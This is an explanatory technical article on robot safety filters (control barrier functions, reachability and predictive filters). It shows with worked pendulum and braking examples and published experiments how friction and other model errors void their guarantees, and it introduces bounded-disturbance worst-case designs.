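# Safety filters under model error: friction, bounded disturbances and probabilistic uncertainty

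## What a safety filter does and what its guarantee assumes

A safety filter is software that runs between a machine's controller and its motors. The controller might be a hand-written program, a policy learned by trial and error, or a person holding a joystick. The controller sends a command many times a second. The filter lets the command through if it is safe and otherwise replaces it, usually with the closest safe command. Engineers have run such filters on quadcopters, robot arms, walking robots and a heavy truck.

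Safety filters are appealing partly because they let engineers design the task controller and the filter separately. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) shows that with a perfect filter, which blocks only commands that really are unsafe, engineers could design the controller without considering safety and the filter without knowing the task, and the machine would still perform as well as safety allows. Nobody can compute the perfect filter for most real robots, so practical filters are approximations that block somewhat more than they need to.

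A safety filter's guarantee is a theorem about a model, meaning the equations the designer uses to describe the machine's motion. It holds for the real machine only to the extent that those equations are accurate.

### Why a harmless command can be fatal

*Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) starts with the example of a car on a bend. If the steering angle fails to match the curve for a fraction of a second, the car may still be on the road but at a position, speed and heading from which no steering can keep it there. It then leaves the road well after the command that caused the failure.

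Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, gives a version simple enough for arithmetic. A vehicle is at distance $p$ from a wall and moves towards it at speed $v$. Its brakes can slow it by at most $u_{\max}$, and the only rule is that it must not hit the wall, so $p \ge 0$. Stopping takes a distance of $v^2/(2u_{\max})$, and the vehicle can therefore avoid a collision only if

$$p \ge \frac{v^2}{2u_{\max}}.$$

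Suppose a vehicle can brake at no more than 1 m/s². If it is one metre from the wall and closing at 2 m/s, it needs two metres to stop. It has not yet violated the safety constraint, but it will hit the wall whatever command it receives.

The *state* $x$ of a machine is a list of numbers that is enough to predict what it does next (for the vehicle, distance and speed). The *command* $u$ is the value the controller chooses at each instant from the set $U$ of values that the motors or brakes can deliver. The *dynamics* are the equation for how the state changes, $\dot x = f(x,u)$, where the dot means rate of change over time. The *constraint set* $X$ contains every state that is not itself a failure, which for the vehicle means every state with $p \ge 0$. A *safe set* $S$ is a part of the constraint set where some allowed command can always keep the state inside $S$. The vehicle's state at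 one metre is in the constraint set but not in any safe set.

A filter that only checks whether a machine with momentum is breaking a rule right now cannot keep it safe. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in general terms. It explains that meeting the constraints at one moment does not ensure meeting them later, so safety requires finding a set of states from which the machine can keep meeting them forever.

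### Control invariance and Nagumo's condition

A set is safe in this sense if it is *control invariant*, meaning that from every state in the set, some sequence of allowed commands keeps the state in the set forever. The constraint set usually lacks this property. The best any filter can do is keep the state in the largest control invariant set inside the constraint set, because failure is unavoidable from every state outside that largest set.

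Finding some safe set is often easy, but it is harder to find one large enough to be useful and then keep the state inside it. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room where nothing else moves. The states in which the robot stands still, touching nothing, form a safe set, but a robot confined to them can't do anything useful.

For the second task there is a result by Nagumo from 1942. Describe the safe set by a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside, so that the boundary is where $h(x)=0$. Fix a control law $u=\kappa(x)$, a rule that assigns a command to each state. Provided that the slope $\nabla h$ of the function is nowhere zero on the boundary, the state can never leave the set if and only if

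$$\dot h(x) = \nabla h(x)\, f(x,\kappa(x)) \ge 0 \quad \text{at every point of the boundary.}$$

Geometrically, the condition requires that the motion at the boundary not point outward. It reduces a question about all future time to a check at single points, which needs only $h$ and the dynamics. But the check uses the direction of motion given by $f$. If the real system moves in a different direction, the check does not show that its motion is safe.

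Nagumo's theorem yields a crude filter that lets every command through while the state is inside the set and switches to a known safe control law at the boundary. This works in theory, but the command tends to jump rapidly back and forth at the boundary, and real motors tolerate this chattering badly. The theorem also has no general counterpart for discrete-time models, because the state can jump from inside the set to outside without ever being on the boundary.

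### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function*, or CBF, avoids the abrupt switch by extending the condition from the boundary to the interior. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) set out the method and applied it to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. It suits machines whose dynamics have the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $f(x)$ is now the motion with no command and $g(x)$ is the effect of the command. The function $h$ counts as a CBF if at every state some allowed command satisfies

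$$\nabla h(x)\,\bigl(f(x)+g(x)u\bigr) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The left side is the rate of change of $h$ according to the model. The function $\alpha$ on the right is increasing, with $\alpha(0)=0$, and is often a constant times $h$. With $\alpha(h) = 0.2\,h$, for instance, $h$ may fall by at most a fifth of its current value per second. The closer the state is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach, and at the boundary the inequality becomes Nagumo's. Outside the set, the right side is positive, so $h$ must rise and the state moves back toward the set.

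The filter itself is a small optimization problem, which a computer solves afresh at every control step:

$$u^\star = \arg\min_{u\in U}\ \tfrac12\|u-u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\bigl(f(x)+g(x)u\bigr)\ge-\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the command the controller proposed. The filter passes it through unchanged if it satisfies the inequality, and otherwise outputs the nearest command that does. Because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in $u$, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve very quickly. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) show in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* that with a single motor and no limit on its torque, the inequality sets a highest or lowest permitted command, and the filter clips the proposed command at that limit.

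The model enters the constraint through $f$ and $g$. The designer also relies on it earlier, to show that $h$ is a CBF. Kim's main complaint about the robotics literature is that authors often skip this step. They write down a *candidate*, typically the distance to an obstacle, and cite the theorem as if some allowed command always satisfied the inequality. That is often false for a machine with momentum and limited brakes. When no allowed command satisfies the inequality, the quadratic program has no solution and the filter has no output. Kim calls the resulting guarantee a tautology, because it amounts to saying that the system is safe if something can keep it safe.

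### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

There is no general recipe for finding a good $h$. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* replaces the search with a computation. Let $d(x)$ be the distance from a state to the edge of the constraint set, positive inside and negative outside. The method computes

$$V(x_0) = \sup_{u(\cdot)}\ \inf_{t\ge 0}\ d(x(t)),$$

the closest approach to failure over all future time, starting from $x_0$, if the controller plays the best possible sequence of commands. If $V$ is negative, even perfect control ends in failure. The states where $V \ge 0$ make up the largest safe set that exists, and wherever $V$ has a slope, the command that makes it rise fastest is an optimal emergency response. The filter passes every command until $V$ drops to a small threshold and then applies that response.

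$V$ has to be computed before deployment. The standard algorithm lays a grid over the state space and works backwards in time at every grid point, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. The filter also uses the dynamics model to choose the emergency command, because the choice depends on where the model predicts each command will lead. Anyone who discovers after deployment that the equations were wrong therefore has to recompute $V$ as well as correct the model used to choose commands.

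### Predictive filters

A *predictive safety filter* never computes the large safe set at all. It needs only a small one, the *terminal safe set* $S_{\text{term}}$, which might be little more than "standing still" or "upright and nearly at rest". At each step $k$ it looks for a plan of $N$ steps that starts as close as possible to the proposed command and ends in the terminal set:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_{\text{des}}-u_0\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_0=x(k),\quad x_{i+1}=F(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i\in X,\quad u_i\in U,\quad x_N\in S_{\text{term}}.$$

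$F$ is the discrete-time dynamics. The machine carries out only the first command, and then the filter plans again. The machine may never go near the terminal set, but it must always be able to reach it.

The guarantee follows by induction. If the filter found a plan at the last step and the machine has carried out its first command, the rest of that plan is still valid and ends in the terminal set. Since the terminal set is control invariant, some command keeps the state there for one more step, and adding it to the end of the old plan gives a valid new one. A filter that finds a plan at the start will therefore find one at every later step. This argument assumes that the machine arrives exactly where $F$ predicted. If it arrives elsewhere, the rest of the old plan may no longer work, and no other valid plan may exist.

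This kind of filter uses the model $N$ times per decision, and each prediction builds on the one before, so small errors can accumulate over the horizon.

Some filters fix the escape manoeuvre in advance, such as braking hard in a straight line, instead of optimizing it. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon et al., 2026) compares three of them. Model predictive shielding simulates one control interval of the proposed behaviour followed by the backup manoeuvre, and switches to the backup if the simulated path breaks a constraint or misses the terminal set. Gatekeeper runs the same simulation for many switching times and follows the controller for as long as a valid escape remains. The backup CBF uses the simulated escape to define a barrier function, then filters the command with a quadratic program. All three test whether the backup would work after a command, so they can intervene when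 the controller was about to do something safe that the backup manoeuvre cannot match.

### An inverted pendulum with an exact model

Wabersich and colleagues tried the main designs on a rod that balances upright on a motor. The mass is 2 kg, the length 1 m, and gravity is rounded to 10 m/s². The state consists of the angle $\theta$ from upright and the angular speed $\dot\theta$, and the command is the motor torque $u$. With these numbers the dynamics are

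$$\ddot\theta = 10\sin\theta + \tfrac12 u .$$

The motor delivers at most 3 N·m in either direction. The constraints require the angle to stay within 0.3 rad (about 17 degrees) of upright and the speed within 0.6 rad/s.

Any safe set must be much smaller than this rectangle. At full torque the motor contributes 1.5 rad/s². Gravity contributes more than that once $\sin\theta$ exceeds 0.15, at an angle of about 0.15 rad, which is half the permitted range. A pendulum at rest at 0.2 rad comfortably meets both constraints, but it will fall past the angle limit because gravity accelerates it outward at 2.0 rad/s² and the motor can pull it back at only 1.5 rad/s².

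The CBF for this pendulum is

$$h(\theta,\dot\theta) = 1 - \frac{\theta^2}{a^2} - \frac{\theta\dot\theta}{ab} - \frac{\dot\theta^2}{b^2}, \qquad a=0.137,\quad b=0.274,$$

with $\alpha(h)=0.2\,h$. The safe set is a tilted ellipse that reaches to about 0.16 rad and 0.32 rad/s and covers roughly 19 percent of the permitted rectangle.

The middle term tilts the ellipse. Alan and colleagues, who introduced this function, show that the term is necessary. Without it, the ellipse would have its tip at $\theta=a$, $\dot\theta=0$. Torque changes the speed, and at that point a small change in speed leaves $h$ unchanged to first order, so no command could satisfy the strict inequality in the formal definition of a CBF. In the tilted ellipse, the pendulum is already swinging back at the points of greatest angle.

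Alan and colleagues used a larger ellipse, with $a=0.25$ and $b=0.5$, and put no limit on the torque. That ellipse would also barely fit inside the constraints here. But it contains the pendulum at rest at 0.2 rad, which a 3 N·m motor cannot keep from falling, so with this motor the ellipse is only a candidate in Kim's sense. Wabersich and colleagues chose their smaller values with the torque limit in mind, and even the smaller ellipse leaves little torque unused. For example, the state $\theta = 0.13$ rad, $\dot\theta = 0.026$ rad/s lies on its boundary. If the controller commands the full +3 N·m outward there, the inequality limits the torque to at most about −2.8 N·m, which the filter outputs. Of that 2.8 N·m, 2.6 N·m cancels gravity as the model computes it.

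For the comparison, the controller was deliberately hostile. It demanded full torque one way for two seconds, full torque the other way for two, and full torque the first way again for two more, before it settled into ordinary balancing. Every filter kept the pendulum within its constraints, and the designs differed in how much they interfered and at what cost:

- The simple switching filter had a small safe set, and its command chattered badly at the edge.
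- The reachability filter used a grid of 101 by 201 points, which took about a minute to process on a laptop. Its safe set was much larger, and it intervened less and chattered less.
- The CBF filter removed the chattering altogether, with a safe set notably smaller than the one from reachability.
- The predictive filter, planning 20 steps of 0.05 seconds, changed the desired commands least overall and did so smoothly, but needed several orders of magnitude more computation while running. With a horizon of only two steps it did worst of all.

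Wabersich and colleagues also computed an ideal filter that had access to all future commands. It overrode the controller only for the first 1.8 seconds. None of the practical filters came close to this, and the differences among them look small compared with their gap from the ideal.

These results are good, but they come from a simulated pendulum that obeyed the same equations used to build the filters. The only discrepancies were numerical, such as the time steps of the predictive filter and the grid of the reachability computation, for which $V$ included a small buffer. The experiment is a fair comparison of filter designs, but it doesn't show how a filter performs on a pendulum that has, say, friction in its pivot.

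### Model error

To talk about a real machine, Wabersich and colleagues split its true dynamics into two parts:

$$\dot x = f_{\text{true}}(x,u) = f(x,u) + e(x,u), \qquad e(x,u) = f_{\text{true}}(x,u) - f(x,u).$$

The first part, $f$, is the *nominal model*, the designer's equations for the system. The second, $e$, is the *model error*, which includes everything the nominal model gets wrong, such as a slightly inaccurate mass or an effect the designer left out. All the filters above are *nominal filters*, meaning that they are designed as if $e$ were zero.

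Writing the error as a function of state and command is a simplification. Hsu and colleagues point out that such a "true" function may not exist, because the same state and command can lead to different motions, for example when the wind changes. They instead use a separate *disturbance* variable $d$ to represent wind, motor wear and modelling error together.

The designer has to describe the model error without knowing its exact value. A *bounded* description gives a set of values the error can take, without probabilities, so the filter has to be safe for every value in the set. A *probabilistic* description gives the error a probability distribution, so the designer can require safety with, say, 99 percent probability.

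The names for the two descriptions vary confusingly. LaValle's textbook *Planning Algorithms* (section 9.2.2, *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*) calls the one without probabilities "nondeterministic", a term it takes from Erdmann. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) calls bounded disturbances "deterministic", which sounds like the opposite but means the same thing. Wabersich and colleagues use "deterministic" in a third sense, for learned models that come with no estimate of their remaining error.

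## How friction and other missing effects break a nominal filter

A nominal filter treats the model error $e$ as zero, but *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on safety filters, notes that real systems rarely, if ever, follow their model precisely. Many of the errors are mundane. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the control model of the humanoid robot TOCABI has a mass of 96 kg, while the real robot weighed 102 kg.

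An error of 6 percent may be harmless or may void the guarantee, depending on which way it pushes the machine and how much slack the filter leaves.

### The missing term

With the error included, the dynamics are $\dot x = f(x)+g(x)u+e(x,u)$, and the chain rule gives the true rate of change of $h$:

$$\dot h = \underbrace{\nabla h(x)\,\bigl(f(x)+g(x)u\bigr)}_{\text{nominal rate}} + \underbrace{\nabla h(x)\,e(x,u)}_{\text{effect of the error}}.$$

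A CBF filter constrains only the nominal rate, and when it overrides the controller, its command lies exactly on the limit. The nominal rate then equals $-\alpha(h)$, so

$$\dot h = -\alpha(h(x)) + \nabla h(x)\,e(x,u).$$

At the boundary of the safe set, $\alpha(h)$ is zero, and only the effect of the error remains. If that effect is negative, $h$ falls below zero and the state leaves the set. An error of any size can cause this, because a filter that changes commands as little as possible has no slack at the boundary.

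Only the part of the error that acts along the gradient of $h$ affects safety. An error parallel to the boundary does no harm, and one that pushes the state inward makes the machine safer than the model predicts. If the controller's commands stay well clear of the limit, the filter rarely intervenes and the error may go unnoticed, so a test with such a controller is weak evidence that a nominal filter is safe.

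A reachability filter applies the strongest useful command instead of the weakest sufficient one. The benefit is limited because even the best command is typically only just enough at the edge of the largest safe set. The threshold on $V$ adds a small buffer, but engineers usually size it for numerical error.

A predictive filter has the same problem. It predicts the next state as $F(x_k,u_k)$, but the machine's actual next state is $F(x_k,u_k)+w_k$, where $w_k$ is the error that accumulates over one step. The induction argument for such filters therefore no longer applies. If the previous plan ran right along a constraint, even a small $w_k$ can leave the filter with no valid plan and so no output. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) presents this nominal version only as a simplified case that assumes perfect model knowledge,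 before it turns to uncertain models.

### Kinds of friction

Dry friction, or Coulomb friction, opposes sliding between two surfaces. Its force depends on how hard the surfaces press together and hardly at all on speed. The friction coefficient $\mu$ is the ratio of the friction force to the pressing force.

Static friction acts while the surfaces are not sliding. It takes whatever value prevents motion, up to a limit, which is again roughly $\mu$ times the pressing force. Viscous friction comes from lubricants and other fluids. It grows with speed and vanishes at standstill. A common model of the friction torque in a joint that turns at speed $\omega$ combines the dry and viscous parts:

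$$\tau_{\text{fric}} = -\tau_c\,\mathrm{sgn}(\omega) - b\,\omega .$$

A machine often moves slowly near the boundary of a safe set. Viscous friction is small at low speeds, but dry friction has its full value at any speed above zero.

For some constraints, leaving joint friction out of the model errs on the safe side. Friction always opposes motion, so it takes kinetic energy out of a robot arm, and a filter that only has to cap that energy can ignore it. *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes such a filter on a Franka robot arm. With a cap of 1 J, the filter only ever added damping, and the arm reached 2.3 J when the filter was off. Ignoring friction could still be unsafe on this arm, because its built-in controller already compensates for friction, and too much compensation would push the arm in its direction of motion and add energy.

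### A pendulum with friction in its pivot

Other constraints require the machine to come back from somewhere, and friction can hinder that return. For example, the balancing pendulum from the previous section, with the ellipse that Wabersich and colleagues chose as its safe set, might have 0.4 N·m of dry friction at its pivot that the model lacks. When the pendulum leans at $\theta=0.15$ rad and is swinging slowly back at $\dot\theta=-0.063$ rad/s, $h$ is about 0.0001, so the state is practically on the boundary.

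The gradient of $h$ is about $(-14.31,\,-2.318)$ and gravity contributes $10\sin 0.15 = 1.494$ rad/s². The nominal rate is

$$(-14.31)(-0.063) + (-2.318)\bigl(1.494+\tfrac12 u\bigr) \approx -2.56 - 1.16\,u ,$$

which is non-negative only if $u \le -2.21$ N·m. If the controller demands torque outward, the filter outputs −2.21 N·m and computes that $h$ will hold steady.

The pendulum is moving toward upright, so friction pushes it outward. The extra 0.4 N·m adds 0.2 rad/s² to the acceleration, and the true rate is

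$$\dot h \approx 0 + (-2.318)(0.2) \approx -0.46 \text{ per second.}$$

The state leaves the safe set, although the motor could have kept it inside. A torque of −2.61 N·m would also have cancelled the friction, and the motor can deliver 3 N·m.

If the controller keeps pushing outward, the pendulum stops at 0.145 rad after about 0.2 seconds in a numerical integration of the equations. The safe set reaches only to 0.137 rad for a pendulum at rest, so the state is outside it, with $h \approx -0.12$. The filter then applies about −2.90 N·m. Balancing gravity takes 2.89 N·m of that, and the remaining 0.01 N·m or so is far too little to overcome static friction, so the pendulum stays stuck.

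The state has left the ellipse, which the theorem guaranteed would never happen, but it has not broken any constraint, since the angle limit is 0.3 rad. The margin is smaller than that limit suggests, because without friction the motor cannot hold the pendulum at rest beyond about 0.15 rad.

Elsewhere in the ellipse, the same friction helps. At $\theta=0.13$ rad, with the pendulum moving outward at 0.026 rad/s, it raises $\dot h$ by about 0.83 because it slows the outward swing. It also helps when the pendulum is returning fast and might overshoot to the other side. With these parameters, friction lowers $\dot h$ only when the pendulum is returning and its speed in rad/s is numerically smaller than its angle in radians.

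### A car that needs friction to stop

A car depends on friction in a different way, because it can brake only as hard as its tyres' grip allows. The danger here is that the model assumes more friction than the road provides.

On a level road the greatest possible deceleration is about $\mu g$, where $g=9.81$ m/s². The stopping condition from the previous section becomes

$$h(p,v) = p - \frac{v^2}{2\mu g} \ge 0 .$$

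Suppose the car approaches a wall at 20 m/s and its model uses a friction coefficient of $\mu=0.8$. A filter that intervenes as late as possible starts braking 25.5 m from the wall. If the true coefficient is 0.4, the car needs 51 m to stop, and it hits the wall at about 14 m/s.

Using the earlier equation, the filter computes that full braking keeps $h$ constant. But the true deceleration is 3.92 m/s² less than the modelled value, and the gradient of $h$ with respect to speed is −2.55, so $h$ falls at 10 metres per second when braking begins.

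The impact speed has a simple formula, $v\sqrt{1-\mu_{\text{true}}/\mu_{\text{assumed}}}$, in which small errors turn out to be surprisingly costly:

| True coefficient | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Speed at the wall, braking from 25.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25.5 m | 0 m/s |
| 0.7 | 29.1 m | 7.1 m/s |
| 0.6 | 34.0 m | 10.0 m/s |
| 0.4 | 51.0 m | 14.1 m/s |
| 0.2 | 101.9 m | 17.3 m/s |

*Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) gives typical friction coefficients of 0.7 to 0.9 for dry roads, 0.4 to 0.7 for wet ones and 0.2 to 0.4 for icy ones. A car whose filter assumes $\mu=0.8$ can therefore hit the wall at 7 m/s even on a dry road, if the actual coefficient is 0.7.

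A predictive filter fails here almost immediately. If it plans in steps of 0.1 seconds and begins full braking 25.5 m from the wall, after one step on the slippery road the car is 23.5 m from the wall and still moving at 19.6 m/s. Under the filter's model, the car now needs 24.5 m to stop, so the optimization has no solution from the second step on.

Even with measured friction, a filter can fail if the measurement covers only the road under the wheels. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) studies a highway scenario in which the friction estimate updates only once the car has entered a new stretch of road. Braking to a stop is a valid backup manoeuvre at normal friction, but when an obstacle lies on or beyond a slippery patch, braking alone can end in a collision because the filter checked the manoeuvre using the friction of the road before the patch.

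*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) applies a reachability filter to a car on race tracks and gives the best figures on how often a wrong friction coefficient causes a violation. With the correct coefficient of 0.92, the filter had no violations in 30 trials on each of 11 held-out tracks. When the true coefficient was 0.72, a filter that assumed 0.92 had violations in 73 percent of trials, and one that assumed 0.52 had them in 17 percent.

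On a slippery surface, overestimating grip is much worse than underestimating it by the same amount. Underestimating it is still unsafe, plausibly because the filter also uses the model to choose its emergency steering, and the best manoeuvre for a car with little grip may be wrong for a car with more. At higher grip, the two errors did similar harm.

A robot's grasp depends on friction. Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025), in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, simulated two arms that hand a box from one to the other without knowing its exact mass or friction coefficient $\mu$. The box starts to slip once the sideways force at a contact reaches $\mu$ times the gripping force. If the true coefficient is half the assumed one, the gripper must squeeze twice as hard to hold the same load.

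### Published failures

Missing effects other than friction can also break a nominal filter. Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Robust Control Barrier Functions From a Controller Design Perspective*, simulated a 30 kg child on a swing, with a motor at the pivot that has to keep the swing within 30 degrees of vertical. The child moves its centre of mass up and down, so the effective length of the swing varies by 20 percent around 1.75 m, at 4.8 rad/s. A filter with full information about this motion kept the swing within its limit. A nominal filter that treated the length as constant let the swing settle into a cycle that peaked beyond 30 degrees.

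The frequency explains much of this result. A pendulum 1.75 m long swings naturally at about 2.4 rad/s. The error varies at twice that frequency, 4.8 rad/s, so it adds energy the way a person pumps a swing. The error is also large, reaching about 2.7 rad/s² within the safe set, nearly as much as gravity's pull back toward vertical at 30 degrees. At other frequencies, or with smaller changes in length, the nominal filter could stay within the limit. But the safe set reaches almost exactly to 30 degrees, so a swing that leaves it at the largest angle breaks the constraint immediately, whereas the balancing pendulum had some room there.

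In *Robust Control Barrier Functions using Uncertainty Estimation with Application to Mobile Robots*, Das and Burdick (2024) tested a nominal CBF filter on a real tracked robot that had to keep its distance from an edge while driving across a 25-degree slope. In the filter's model, the robot moves exactly where it points, at the commanded speed. But the slope had patches of higher-friction carpet, and the robot slipped when only one of its tracks was on a patch. The filter, running at 50 Hz, let the robot leave the safe set.

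For example, if the robot drives parallel to the edge at 0.5 m/s and slides 10 degrees downhill of its heading, it gets almost 9 cm closer to the edge every second, while the filter computes a constant distance. The robot cannot drive sideways, so it can't cancel this slip directly and has to turn uphill.

The same paper includes a simulated motor that drives its load through a spring. The nominal filter kept the system safe on the nominal model but not on the true one. A more cautious filter, which allowed for errors in the motor's equation but not in the load's, also failed.

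In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, a Unitree GO2 walking robot had to cross a course 3 m long and 1 m wide at 1 m/s, over a sideways-tilted ramp covered in slippery plates. The robot consistently broke the constraint as the slope pushed it sideways, both with the filter that assumed zero disturbance and with no filter.

*LBA-CBF* (2026) tested a safety filter on a small car whose model has four uncertain parameters, the friction coefficient and cornering stiffness of the front and rear tyres. When the filter estimated these parameters during the drive, the car completed six laps on plastic tyres, which slipped constantly, and five on rubber tyres. When the filter used the nominal model, the car left the track and crashed in both experiments. The paper attributes the crashes to the nominal model being too conservative, which made the filter pull the car far off its intended path.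 This suggests that a wrong model can be dangerous even when it is pessimistic.

In the tests reported in *Rollover Prevention for Mobile Robots with Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, Ames and Burdick, 2024), a tracked robot on a slope of about 27 degrees left its safe set under the "nominal controller", which was the controller without any filter. Two filters also failed. One included an allowance for disturbances that was too small. The other used the last three measurements to estimate how fast its gravity readings were changing, and noise in those estimates caused violations. The tests therefore show that a filter can fail because of a bad bound or a bad sensor signal, but they provide little evidence about a filter with no error term.

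Most of these papers compare their own method with the nominal filter under conditions that bring out the nominal filter's weakness. Das and Burdick, for example, chose a path that would violate the constraint without a filter. The results show that such failures happen on real machines, but not how common they are in ordinary use. The hardware tests involve friction against the ground, often mixed with slopes or other tyre properties. None isolates friction inside a joint, so only calculation supports the pendulum example.

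### Slow motors and torque limits

Motor lag can also make a filter fail, because the state may cross the boundary before the safe command takes effect. This lag does not quite fit the form $e(x,u)$, since the torque depends on the motor current, which is not part of the nominal state.

Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, simulated a two-joint arm that had to swing half a turn among five circular obstacles. The filter's model assumed that the motor current follows the voltage instantly. They tested ten motor inductances, corresponding to response times from about 2 to 58 milliseconds. The arm stayed safe with the faster motors but violated its constraints with the slower ones, even though the filter included a small margin.

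Model error can also increase the torque a filter needs. At the pendulum state discussed above, 0.4 N·m of friction raised the required torque from 2.21 to 2.61 N·m. With 0.8 N·m, it would be 3.01 N·m, slightly more than the motor can deliver, so no filter could keep the state inside that ellipse. A valid CBF for the nominal model may therefore be only a candidate CBF, in Kim's sense, for the real machine.

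### How much error a CBF tolerates

CBF filters have some built-in tolerance because their inequality also steers the state back toward the safe set when it is outside. Daş and colleagues formally state that if the controller satisfies the inequality everywhere, not just inside the set, a state that starts outside converges to the set.

The tolerance can be quantified. Let $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$ and suppose the error never lowers $\dot h$ by more than $\delta$. Then

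$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h - \delta ,$$

and if $h$ starts above $-\delta/\gamma$ it stays above it. The state may leave the safe set, but it remains in a somewhat larger one, and a smaller error means a smaller excess. Alan and colleagues describe this as a graceful degradation of the guarantee, and the literature on *input-to-state safety* studies it in detail. It is a good reason not to expect disaster from every small error.

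This argument holds only if some allowed command satisfies the inequality at every state in the larger set, a condition that can easily fail for the pendulum. Suppose an unbalanced load pushes it outward with a steady 0.4 N·m. Even if $\delta$ is only 0.46, as in the earlier state, the formula with $\gamma=0.2$ gives a lower bound of −2.3 on $h$. For a pendulum at rest, this corresponds to an angle of about 0.25 rad, still within the 0.3 rad limit. But the load leaves the motor only 2.6 N·m to work against gravity, which is enough to hold the pendulum only up to 0.13 rad. Beyond that angle, a pendulum at rest falls under any allowed command.

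Even where the motor is strong enough, the larger set has to fit inside the constraint set. On the swing, there was almost no space between the two sets. For the car, the pull back toward the safe set has no effect because the brakes are already at their limit when the state leaves that set.

Increasing $\gamma$ shrinks the excess, but it also lets the state approach the boundary faster, and a digital filter can only react at its next update. *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports this problem in a soft, air-driven robot that had to limit its contact force. With very large values of $\gamma$ and related settings, the robot could violate the constraint both in simulation and on hardware. The paper attributes this mainly to the robot moving far enough between updates to leave the safe set. A designer also needs a value for $\delta$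 to determine whether the tolerance is sufficient, and a nominal model does not provide one.

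## Bounded disturbance sets and worst-case filters

A nominal filter has no slack at the edge of its safe set. The obvious repair is to decide how large the model error could be and to design the filter for every error up to that size. The model then gets a second input, the disturbance $d$:

$$x_{k+1} = F(x_k,u_k,d_k),\qquad d_k\in D .$$

The designer chooses the set $D$, for instance all pivot torques between −0.4 and 0.4 N·m, and gives its members no probabilities. Hsu and colleagues write the *robust safety condition* as

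$$x_k\in X\quad\text{for all }k\ge 0\text{ and every sequence }d_0,d_1,d_2,\dots\text{ in }D .$$

A worst-case filter must keep the system safe under every sequence of disturbances from the set $D$, including very unlikely ones, such as a gust that always changes direction at the worst possible moment. The safe set $S$ must therefore be *robustly control invariant*, which means that some control law $\pi$ keeps the next state $F(x,\pi(x),d)$ in $S$ for every state $x$ in $S$ and every $d$ in $D$.

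Hsu and colleagues argue that such guarantees are conditional on the set $D$, in reply to engineers who object that absolute safety is impossible. The set describes part of the conditions in which the machine should work, much like the weather and roads for which a manufacturer approves a self-driving car. A designer can always find a $D$ that fits the machine's recorded behaviour, but it may be useless. In their extreme example, the disturbance is the next state itself, so no command has any influence on safety.

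### Unknown but bounded errors

Control theorists developed the bounded-set description of disturbances in the late 1960s, largely as an alternative to modeling them as random noise. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Minimax Control Problem for Sampled Linear Systems*, chose commands for the worst disturbance in a given set. In the same year, Schweppe's *Recursive State Estimation* introduced the phrase "unknown but bounded" to a wide audience and used ellipsoids to enclose every state consistent with the measurements.

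Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, came closest to the modern safety filter. They asked when a controller can keep the state inside a prescribed sequence of sets whatever the disturbance does, and answered by working backwards. For a fixed constraint set, their recursion starts with $S_0=X$ and repeatedly discards states:

$$S_{j+1}=\{x\in X:\ \text{some } u\in U \text{ gives } F(x,u,d)\in S_j \text{ for every } d\in D\}.$$

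The set $S_j$ contains the states from which the controller can guarantee $j$ more safe steps. Under mild conditions, these sets shrink towards the largest robust safe set as $j$ grows.

Nagumo's condition also carries over, since the motion at the boundary must not point outward for any disturbance in $D$. For linear models this leads to an efficient design method. Pordal, Sharifi and BaniAsad (2026), in *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics*, look for an ellipsoid $x^{\mathsf T}Px\le 1$ and a control law $u=Kx$ such that

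$$x^{\mathsf T}P\,(Ax+BKx+Ed)\le 0$$

at every boundary point and for every disturbance of length at most one. A single convex optimization finds a large ellipsoid and the control law together, within the limits on state and command. They extend the method to the rotation of a quadcopter by bounding the nonlinear part of its equations. The resulting filter kept the rotation angle within its limit in three simulated flights.

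### A game between controller and disturbance

The backward recursion has a counterpart in game theory, which Isaacs developed in the 1950s for problems of pursuit and evasion. The controller tries to keep the machine as far as possible from failure, and an imaginary opponent picks the disturbance to bring it as close as possible. Let $\ell(x)$ be the distance to the edge of the constraint set, negative outside it. The value of the game satisfies the *Isaacs equation*,

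$$V(x)=\min\Bigl\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u\in U}\ \min_{d\in D}\ V\bigl(F(x,u,d)\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

The first term is the current distance from failure, and the second is the minimum distance that the controller can guarantee from the next step on. The states with $V\ge 0$ form the largest robust safe set. The filter passes a command if $V$ stays non-negative after the command for every disturbance. Otherwise, it applies the command that attains the maximum.

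Putting the minimum inside the maximum lets the opponent see the command before choosing the disturbance, an advantage that Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*. Real friction has no such advantage, but a guarantee that holds against an informed opponent also holds against an uninformed one.

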